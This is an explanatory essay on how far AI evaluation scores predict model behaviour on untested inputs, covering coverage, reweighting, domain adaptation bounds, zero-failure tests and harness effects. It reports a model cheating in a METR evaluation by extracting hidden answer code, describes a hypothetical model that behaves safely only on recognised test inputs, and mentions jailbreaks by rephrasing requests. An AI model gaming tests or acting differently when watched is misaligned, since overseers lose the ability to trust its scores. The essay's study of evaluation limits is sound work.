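# Whether evaluation performance predicts how a model behaves on inputs that evaluations never sampled

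## What an evaluation samples, and what it is used to predict

An AI evaluation tests a model on a chosen set of inputs. Developers run evaluations while they build a model and again before they release it. Companies run them to pick a supplier, and governments run them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Most of these people want to know how the model will behave later, with other people, on inputs that nobody tried.

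In an evaluation, a model answers a set of items, which are individual questions or tasks. A grader, which may be a person, another model or an automatic check, marks each answer, and the score sums up the marks, usually as a percentage. In MMLU, a well-known set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, an automatic check compares each answer with an answer key. When many developers run the same items and compare their scores, the evaluation serves as a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how benchmarks grew from an aid to funding decisions into the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models.

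The machine learning researcher Benjamin Recht, in *Benchmarking Culture*, defines evaluation as measuring the difference between "articulated expectations of a system and its actual performance". By that definition, a percentage is incomplete unless someone also states what they expected of the model, and on which inputs.

### The basic terms

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a model to answer customers' messages. Its staff write 500 test questions, half about opening hours and half about medicines, and check the model's answers.

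An *input* is everything the model receives before it answers. Here that means the chain's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any tools the model can call (such as a stock lookup), any files, and the customer's latest message. Two customers can type the same words but send different inputs if one mentioned a pregnancy three messages earlier.

An *input region* is a set of inputs defined by a feature chosen in advance. Examples are messages in Polish, messages longer than 300 words, and messages with a photograph. A region is *unsampled* if the evaluation contains no items from it.

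*Register* is the way a text is worded. "What is the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for an adult?" and "had 2 at lunch n 2 just now is that ok" are about the same medicine but in different registers. The hurried version also leaves out the tablets' strength and the person's age.

The *deployment distribution* is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use. It affects the overall rate of correct answers even if the model behaves as it did in the test. Say the model got 98% of the opening-hours questions right and 86% of the medicine questions, for a score of 92%. If four customers in five ask about medicines, the same two rates give an overall rate of 0.8 × 86% + 0.2 × 98% = 88.4%.

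An *outcome* is what an answer brought about or got right, established independently of how good it looked. For example, a grader can check whether the dose in an answer matches the approved leaflet. An *impression* is how good the answer seemed to the person or model that graded it. A courteous, confident answer with the wrong dose can make an excellent impression. Evaluations sometimes record outcomes and sometimes record impressions, and the resulting percentages look alike.

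### When a region counts as unsampled

Whether an input counts as "unsampled" depends on how inputs are grouped into regions. Hardly any customer will type one of the 500 test questions word for word, so if every distinct message is its own region, the evaluation covered almost nothing that customers send. It covered everything if "messages to a pharmacy" is a single region. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither helps predict how the model will respond to customers.

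The remedy is to choose the feature before looking at the results. If a chain decides before the test that language matters, it can count its Polish items and discover that it has none. If it waits for a complaint, it can always find a description that puts the complaint outside the test (a message in Polish, on a Sunday, about eye drops), and the model's supplier can always find one that puts it inside.

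Test items can be new to a model without coming from a new region of inputs. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, presented a set of abstract turn-based games. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The foundation withholds the games it uses for official scores, so each one should be new to the model. But all the games share a format, so a high score is evidence about small, unfamiliar games of that format.

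Some gaps in coverage matter more than others. If 4 of the pharmacy's 500 questions are in Polish, the evaluation did sample Polish, but four answers are too few to estimate an error rate well, and adding more Polish questions would fix this. Other kinds of input are missing from the evaluation but resemble the tested inputs in everything that affects the answer. Messages sent on Sundays are probably like this, so it is reasonable to predict how the model will handle them without testing any. A gap is serious when the untested inputs differ from the tested ones in a feature that changes what the model does. This may be true of messages that omit a tablet's strength and of conversations in which the model has a new tool for placing orders.

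A forecaster cannot tell from the score alone which kind of gap they are facing. They need a linking assumption, which is a claim, based on something other than the score, that the model behaves similarly on tested and untested inputs. Scores can differ a good deal even between two sets of tasks from the same benchmark. ARC Prize verifies outside submissions by comparing their scores on public and withheld tasks. Its testing policy treats the two scores as in good agreement if they are within 15 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-3, or within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark whose two sets are closer in difficulty.

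### Levels, rankings and absences

People use the same score to make different kinds of prediction. A *level prediction* is about a rate, such as that the model will answer about 92% of customers correctly. A *ranking prediction* is that one model will do better than another. An *absence prediction* is that some failure will not occur.

Suppose the pharmacy chain tested two models, which scored 92% and 84%, and neither recommended a harmful dose. Once the service opens, customers leave out facts that the staff's questions had always included, and the models answer only 72% and 64% of messages correctly. The ranking prediction was right, and the chain bought the better model, but the level prediction was 20 points too high for both.

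The prediction that the model would give no harmful answers was weak from the start. If the chosen model recommends a harmful dose once in 1,000 messages, both in the test and in use, a 500-item test would show no harmful answers about 61% of the time (0.999^500 ≈ 0.61). At 20,000 messages a month, the chain should expect about 20 harmful answers a month. Scores can also be good estimates of how well two models will perform without reliably showing which is better. If the models had scored 85% and 84%, both scores might have been nearly right for real customers while their order was due to chance.

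The prediction that matters depends on who is using the score. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* separates formative uses, where a score guides people who are still building a system, from summative ones, where it certifies that the system is ready. A developer choosing between two versions mostly needs to know which is better, can use a rough score, and bears much of the harm from a mistake. A regulator usually needs to know how well the system performs in absolute terms, or that it doesn't behave in a particular way, and a wrong certificate harms users who had no part in the measurement.

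The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in an essay, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, that model rankings are the "primary scientific export" of benchmarks. In the 2010s, when researchers competed to classify the photographs in a dataset called ImageNet, the order of the models largely carried over to other datasets. It even carried over to ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. A later profile of Hardt, Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), reports the view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed.

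That evidence is strong, but it concerns a somewhat different question from the pharmacy's. In the ImageNot comparison, researchers trained each model design from scratch on the new images and showed that a better design stays better when retrained on new data. The pharmacy has a finished model and will not retrain it for each new kind of message.

Hardt also doubts that the old stability extends to language models. Developers train them on huge scrapes of the web, so a worse model can rank higher because its training data happened to include far more material resembling the test. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can also change the order at the top.

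### The inference, premise by premise

Written out in full, the step from a score to a forecast looks like this:

1. The model scored well on the sampled items.
2. The score measures the property that people care about.
3. The model has that property in the untested region too.
4. Therefore the model will behave well in the untested region.

The first premise is a documented fact. The second is about grading and the third is about coverage, and either can be false while the other is true.

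Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, make nearly the same distinction using terms from measurement theory. Construct validity concerns whether a system's outputs support the meaning people attach to them. External validity concerns whether the evidence extends to the people, circumstances and period in which the system will operate. Their example is software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software's grading is sound because the disease has visible signs and ophthalmologists supplied the reference diagnoses. It is still unclear whether the software can guide referrals in a particular clinic, because the clinic may have blurrier photographs and different patients.

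Errors in grading can be just as large. *The Automated Understudy*, an essay on benchmarks, describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if the cheating runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Testing the model on more tasks would not have settled which figure to use, because that depends on how cheating should be counted.

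In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra "the best model in the world for scientists". This is a prediction about how models would rank on everything scientists might ask of them. In support, OpenAI cites record scores on one benchmark of scientific work in a computer terminal and on another that involves interpreting biological data and running experiments on simulated systems. Even if both scores are accurate, the graders may not have rewarded what a scientist would value, and the lead may not extend to planning a field study or refereeing a paper.

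### The set-up is part of the input

Test items always reach a model through software called a harness. The harness supplies the system prompt, connects the tools and controls how much of a long conversation the model receives at each step. By the definition above, whatever it passes to the model is part of the input, so two evaluations with identical items can sample different regions if their harnesses differ.

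ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually clean example because ARC Prize reports results from two set-ups. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 figures for the two GPT-6.2 models.

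| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |

These percentages are not shares of games won. They compare the number of actions a model takes with the number that human players needed.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how memory can matter so much. In the official set-up of July 2026, the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from reporting a higher score, but ARC Prize's own runs with later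 models show an effect in the same direction.

The three models rank in the same order in both columns of the table, but their scores differ by 30 to 43 points between the columns. Rankings can also change with the harness. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at several reasoning-effort settings. In the Standard harness, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning off and 17.5% at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, low effort scored slightly higher, at 98.0% against 96.7% with reasoning off. The foundation's policy is to use single runs without averaging, so this narrow lead may be chance.

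Comparing scores across the columns is misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's score was 99.9%, but part of the gain came from the software around the newer model. That software, the adapter, supplies memory but no solutions to the games, so the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which emphasizes the gap between 99.9% and 62.7%, goes too far. Other set-ups can do more than supply memory. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

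ARC Prize describes its two harnesses as ways to answer different questions, which is also the right way to read their scores when forecasting. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter score better predicts how GPT-6.2 Astra will perform in ChatGPT, because OpenAI's products also retain reasoning and condense long conversations. A programmer whose software discards the reasoning should expect performance closer to the Standard result. Both scores come from the same kind of game, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize cautions that the benchmark does not represent the complexity of the real world.

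## What a score can establish about inputs nobody tested

When users send a different mix of inputs from the one in a test, evaluators who know both mixes can correct the score for the difference, as long as the test contains some items of every kind that users send.

### Reweighting the test sample

Let p(x) be the share of real use that input x accounts for, and q(x) its share of the test. Let f(x) be the probability that the model fails on x. The failure rate in use is the sum of p(x) × f(x) over all inputs, which can also be written as

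Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x).

The two sides are equal because q(x) cancels. The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution, so an evaluator can estimate it from test results. The evaluator marks each item 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, multiplies the mark by the weight p(x)/q(x), and averages the products. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Half the questions in the pharmacy's test were about medicines, but four in five customers ask about them. Each medicine question therefore gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each opening-hours question a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With failure rates of 14% on medicine questions and 2% on opening-hours questions, the estimated overall failure rate is 0.5 × 1.6 × 14% + 0.5 × 0.4 × 2% = 11.6%, consistent with the 88.4% of correct answers calculated earlier.

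The method can work well between similar tests. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) predicted how four CodeLlama models would score on programming benchmarks by reweighting their results on other benchmarks. It estimated p and q from numerical representations of the prompts. Across nine benchmarks, its predictions of code-correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average and 1.9% at worst. However, all the benchmarks consisted of coding tasks, and the predictions were for average scores, in which errors on individual prompts can cancel out.

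The estimate becomes unstable when q(x) is small. Suppose messages with photographs make up 20% of use but only 5 of the 500 test items. Each of the five then has a weight of 20, so one wrong answer among them raises the estimated overall failure rate by 4 percentage points. Shi and colleagues cap extreme weights, which steadies the estimate but can bias it.

Reweighting fails when q(x) is zero. If the test has no photographs, their weight is 0.2/0, which is undefined, and there is no test result to multiply by it. The calculation still produces a number from the other items, but that number contains no information about a fifth of use. Reweighting therefore requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is, which is called an overlap condition. Shi and colleagues state this as their first assumption. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues,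 2026) imposes the same condition on its deployment-weighted benchmark scores.

Like coverage, overlap depends on how the evaluator groups inputs. If x is "a question about medicines" instead of a complete input, the test inputs and the inputs in use overlap easily. But f(x) is then an average over many messages, and the average may be lower for the staff's tidy questions than for the customers' hurried ones. Coarser categories give more overlap but require a stronger assumption about the messages within each category.

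### Why ungraded messages do not fill the gap

Companies can collect real messages cheaply. Research on domain adaptation helps address whether enough of these messages could make up for missing test items, even if nobody grades the model's answers. In domain adaptation, a program learns from labelled examples of one kind (the source) and must then perform well on another kind (the target), for which it has examples but no labels. Learning to predict a model's failures has the same form, with the graded test items as the source and the ungraded messages as the target.

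Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might make such learning possible:

- similar inputs: the source and target inputs have similar distributions;
- a shared rule: some rule available to the learner works well on both;
- covariate shift: any given input has the same distribution of labels in both.

Many methods rely on covariate shift, but the theorems show that it does not guarantee success unless the inputs are also similar and a shared rule exists. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes cases where, with a probability above one half, the learner can be wrong on more than half of the target inputs.

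Ben-David and colleagues also describe pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but where learning by reweighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly damages it on the other. A forecaster therefore cannot find out from the available data whether reweighting is helping. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often practical tasks are like this.

There are positive results too. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates one from Ben-David and others:

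target error ≤ source error + 2d + c.

Here d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs, and c measures how much the correct labels differ between source and target. If the distributions are close and the labels agree, a low source error implies a low target error. If the test and real use have no inputs in common, d equals 1, and the formula allows an error rate of 200%, which rules out nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise says that making two sets of inputs look similar "cannot create labels where there is no source information".

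Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that ungraded messages still help in some settings, although even under very strong assumptions the number of examples needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* also describes a newer approach in which the learner may reject the target sample instead of making a prediction. An evaluator could similarly compare real messages with the test items and decline to forecast if they differ too much.

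### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose a model answers 520 prompts without a single failure. That is the size of AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark. If the true failure rate on such prompts is h, and the prompts are independent, the probability of a clean result is (1 − h)^520. To find the 95% upper bound, set this probability to 5% and solve for h:

1. (1 − h)^520 = 0.05
2. 520 × ln(1 − h) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
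3. For small h, ln(1 − h) ≈ −h, so h ≈ 3/520 ≈ 0.58%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an exact upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this bound, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

The bound applies only to inputs of the kinds tested. Suppose those kinds make up 98% of use, and the test sampled them in the same proportions as they occur there. The overall failure rate is then

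0.98 × (rate in tested regions) + 0.02 × (rate in untested regions).

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits accuracy in the same way, into a part with enough data behind it and a "blind" part. The test puts an upper limit of 0.58% on the failure rate on tested inputs. The failure rate on untested inputs could still be anything from 0 to 100%, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.98 × 0.58% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.6%. For a pharmacy that receives 20,000 messages a month, the untested 2% is 400 messages, and the test result is compatible with the model failing on none of them or all of them.

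Ten times as many prompts of the same kind, all without a failure, would lower the upper bound on the overall failure rate only from 2.6% to about 2.1%, and no number of them could bring it below 2%. Just twenty prompts from the missing region, also without a failure, would limit the failure rate there to about 14%, so the region could add at most 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate instead of 2.

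### Estimating how much of use is unseen

The 2% in that example was an assumption, but Good-Turing estimation offers a way to measure it. The mathematician I. J. Good published the method in 1953. *STADS* (2018), a paper on software testing, recounts that Good credited Alan Turing with developing it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

The method estimates the probability that the next item will be of a kind that has not yet appeared. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items. An item that is the only one of its kind would have been new if it had been drawn last, so this fraction shows how often an item would have been new, given all the others.

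Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give a small example with answers instead of inputs. They asked a language model the same question about oil producers 15 times and grouped the answers by meaning. One meaning occurred eight times, two occurred twice each, and three occurred once each. The estimated probability that another answer would have a new meaning is the share of answers whose meaning occurred only once, 3/15 = 0.20, against a true value of 0.21 in their example. In such a small sample, though, a single answer can change the estimate noticeably. If one of the eight matching answers had instead repeated one of the three rare meanings, the estimate would have been 2/15 ≈ 0.13.

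The pharmacy could draw 500 past messages at random and sort them by the medicine they mention. If ten medicines appear exactly once, about 10/500 = 2% of future messages will mention a medicine that the sample lacks. If the pharmacy uses these 500 messages as its test, this figure estimates the share of future messages about medicines the test doesn't cover, but not how the model will behave on them. The estimate also depends on assumptions. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, even as samples grow, the ratio of the estimate to the true value is certain to approach 1 only under certain conditions on how the categories (here, medicines) are distributed.

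The calculation requires items from real use, because the people who write a benchmark decide how many items of each kind to include. If they write one question about each of 500 medicines, the formula gives an unseen share of 100%. If they write two questions about each of 250 medicines, it gives 0%. Neither figure measures how many of customers' questions would be about medicines missing from the benchmark.

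Even with real data, the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the inputs. Pal and colleagues studied motion-sensor recordings of everyday activities. Sorting one dataset by activity gave 14 categories, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The share of use with too little data rose as the categories became finer, and at a still finer division about 95% of use fell into categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same 95% in records of 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take the match as a sign that the problem is general. But sorting a small sample into many narrow categories will nearly always leave most of them with few examples, so the figure reflects the choice of categories as well as the data.

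*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to kinds of failure. Its method bounds the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, and developers can check the bound after every session and stop testing when it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which another model had identified failures that fell into 538 categories. The bound fell below 10% after an average of 3,045 sessions. Test inputs may come from a different distribution than real use, but only if the evaluators know the ratio between the two distributions and that ratio has an upper limit, which is the overlap condition again. The method treats all failures alike, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can limit the expected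 harm from events too rare to detect if the harm those events could cause has no upper limit.

### How much a clean result should change beliefs

Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift someone's opinion of a model. The paper compares two hypotheses. Under the "elevated" hypothesis, the model gives harmful answers at a rate p (now a single number, not a distribution). Under the "acceptable" hypothesis, the rate is r × p, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n prompts is the probability of that result under the elevated hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

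[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio near 1 means the result is almost no evidence. For 520 clean prompts, with p = 1% and r = 0.5, the ratio is about 0.07, which lowers a 50% probability of elevated risk to about 7%. With p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

The same formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen strength of evidence:

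n ≥ −ln τ / (p(1 − r)).

Here n is the number of independent prompts, ln is the natural logarithm, and p and r are as before. τ (tau) is the factor by which the clean result should multiply the odds of elevated risk, so τ = 0.1 means a tenfold reduction. Kaur derives τ from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, τ should be 0.01. The table gives Kaur's exact figures for r = 0.5.

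| What a clean result should achieve | Prompts needed at p = 1% | Prompts needed at p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of elevated risk (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 |
| Cut the odds tenfold (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 |
| Keep the chance of passing a model with rate p below 5% | 299 | 2,995 |

AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to cut the odds of a 1% harm rate tenfold, but too small to halve the odds of a 0.1% rate. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 70,000. For rarer harms, developers need other evidence, such as extrapolation from more frequent failures.

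Testing by skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks would succeed with a probability of 90% if a model were unsafe and 10% if it were acceptable. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to reduce the odds as much. These percentages are illustrative, and developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate the real ones. If an attack works equally well on safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no evidence about whether a model is safe, however high its usual success rate.

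The formula assumes that prompts are independent, and benchmark prompts often aren't. Many share a template, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between results from the same template, 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones.

The calculations also do not show whether the prompts resemble real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and another safety benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries, on a measure based on word frequencies. A measure based on a neural network's representation of sentences gave nearly the same scores, 0.19 and 0.055.

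This gap is real, but a difference in wording need not produce a difference in the model's behaviour. Some gap is expected, because texts on any one theme will resemble each other more than they resemble general conversation. Kaur also points out that the real queries represent ordinary use, while safety benchmarks imitate people who are trying to cause harm. The benchmarks could therefore be far from ordinary queries and still be close to real attacks. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

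### Models that pass every test and fail elsewhere

Two imaginary models show how little test results alone establish about untested inputs. The first is a lookup table of every test question and its correct answer. It scores 100% but cannot answer any other question. The second checks whether each input belongs to the test, then uses a harmless component for test inputs and a dangerous one for all others. Users may therefore encounter a great deal of dangerous behaviour that evaluators never saw.

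Nobody thinks that current models work in either of these ways. The argument depends only on each imaginary model producing the same test results as a model that really is capable or safe. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell them apart under any grading rule. A second test doesn't solve the problem in principle, because a larger table could include that test too.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives a mathematical version that does not require a model to identify tests. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test drives include very little snow, but whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Compare a safe car with one that is unsafe only in snow. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two, any estimate of the failure rate in use will have an average error of at least

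(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m.

In this formula, m is the number of test drives, ε is the share of test drives with snow, δ is the share of the owner's drives with snow, and L is the difference between the car's failure rates in snow and elsewhere. Suppose testers make 1,000 drives, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of snow. The owner always drives in snow, and the unsafe car fails on 40% of snowy drives but never otherwise. The formula gives (1 × 0.4/4) × 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.09, an average error of at least 9 percentage points. The error arises because about 90% of the time the testers meet no snow, so both cars produce the same record. The testers must then give the same forecast for a car that never fails and a car that fails on 40% of its owner's drives.

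### Which assumptions evidence could support

A natural objection is that these arguments would discredit all induction, since all induction needs assumptions. A drug trial, for example, cannot logically rule out that the drug works only on its participants. Kaur notes that after failures such as thalidomide, medicine began to require trials large enough to support the claims based on them, rather than concluding that trials are uninformative.

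The reply is right that the possibility of failure is no reason to expect it. Ordinary facts can also make some possibilities very unlikely. Someone has to know the test questions to build a lookup table, so if the evaluators kept the questions secret, a high score is strong evidence against a lookup table. But the reply leaves open which assumption a forecaster should make, and two people who make different assumptions can draw opposite conclusions from the same clean result. Mukundan and colleagues explain why further testing may not settle such a disagreement. If two accounts predict the same observations, more observations of that kind cannot decide between them. Deciding requires a new kind of evidence or a justified reason to exclude one account.

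One assumption that could extend a score to untested inputs is smoothness, which means that a model behaves similarly on similar inputs. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) adapts Good-Turing estimation to use distances between inputs. Instead of counting kinds that occur once, it counts items that have no other item within a chosen distance. Their share estimates the probability that a new input will be far from everything in the sample. Evaluators can test smoothness by making small changes to prompts and checking how often the result changes. It is hard to find a measure of distance that fits the model's behaviour. "Took 2 tablets" and "took 20 tablets" are almost identical as text but need very different answers. Models can also respond differently to requests with the same meaning. Kaur cites published attacks that get past a model's refusals by putting a request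 into the past tense, another language or a code.

Another candidate is a shared mechanism, the assumption that whatever produces good answers on tested inputs also operates on untested ones. Suppose the pharmacy's model did well in English because it looked up each dose in the official leaflet. Staff who cannot read Polish can still check the tool records to see whether the model opens the leaflet for Polish messages. If it does, they have some reason to expect correct doses, although the model could still misread the question. If it answers from memory, the English score is a poor guide to its Polish answers. The check matters because models can succeed through shortcuts. Mukundan and colleagues warn that when researchers randomly split one dataset into training and test items, both sets can contain the same misleading cue, so a model that relies on the cue will pass.

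A forecaster may also know how the developer trained the model. If training covered Polish conversations about medicines as thoroughly as English ones, it is reasonable to guess that the model will perform similarly in both languages. If training included no such Polish conversations, the forecast depends on how well the model transfers what it learned from English. Researchers can study how training data affects performance by training models on different data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) describes an experiment with 81 models, trained on 4.68 million prompts in total and then tested on 57,600 prompts that differed from the training prompts in ways that plausibly arise after release. It reports that the prompts people send change considerably over time and that these changes affect performance. Training records may therefore support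 a forecast for the inputs users send at release, but the forecast needs to be rechecked as those inputs change. Most customers, including the pharmacy, cannot inspect the records and have to rely on the developer's description.

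## Whether model rankings carry over to new kinds of input

The ImageNot comparison showed that a ranking of model designs can stay the same on new inputs when researchers retrain each design. The pharmacy, however, needs evidence about finished models. Much of the early evidence on this comes from image recognition.

### Models on a line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They tested each model on images like those in its training data and on images from a different source, then plotted the two accuracies against each other, with one point per model. In many comparisons the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

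| Familiar images | New images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of the same dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of the same dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models that had first learned from ImageNet | Photographs from cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
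| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Photographs from cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new images that the line accounts for, so 1 means a perfect fit. Using less training data, training for less time or changing a network's size moved CIFAR-10 models only along the line.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy into a probit, written Φ⁻¹, which is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area to its left. The probit of 50% is 0, and the probit of 90% is about 1.28. The line then has the form

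Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + b.

Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar images would get about 82% on the new ones, and a model with 80% would get about 72%. Both scores fall, but their order stays the same. Someone who has tested a few dozen models on both kinds of image can also use the line to predict how accurate a model tested only on familiar images will be on the new ones. Drawing the line requires graded results on the new images, though, so the method doesn't work for inputs on which nobody has tested any model.

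Miller and colleagues show how such a line could arise in a simplified case. A classifier must separate two clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. In the new data, the distance between the centres changes by a factor α, the spread changes by a factor γ, and the centres also shift by β in a random direction. For classifiers that draw a straight boundary, with probability at least 1 − δ,

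|Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)| ≤ (β/(γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d).

The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, so in high dimensions every classifier lies close to a line with slope α/γ. This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to the direction a classifier relies on, so the random shift hardly affects any classifier. The theorem requires the shift to be unrelated to the classifiers. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar inputs can differ widely in accuracy on the shifted ones.

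Whether rankings carry over therefore depends on whether the change in the inputs is related to how the models differ. In one exception that Miller and colleagues found, models had to detect tumours in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The fit was also poor when the researchers added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44). It improved to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, as their theory predicts.

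On the wildlife photographs, models that had first learned from ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch. When two models lie on different lines, the one with lower accuracy on familiar photographs can be more accurate on new ones.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Language models resemble the wildlife case, because each developer trains on a different and often secret mixture of text. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.52, which means that, ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on the order of 76% of model pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Benchmarks of the same skill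 did not necessarily agree much better, as tau was 0.55 between the two mathematics benchmarks.

One explanation is that developers prepared the models unequally, the concern Hardt raises about language models. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue that this may be why one family of models seems better than another. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Shadows*, trained small language models on different data while keeping model design and the amount of training fixed. They report that data resembling benchmarks improved narrow test scores but limited broader generalisation.

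To prepare the models equally, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt trained each one on examples from a benchmark before testing it on that benchmark, which produced 1,464 adapted models. Agreement between the benchmarks' model rankings rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of model pairs in the same order on average. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose to 0.84.

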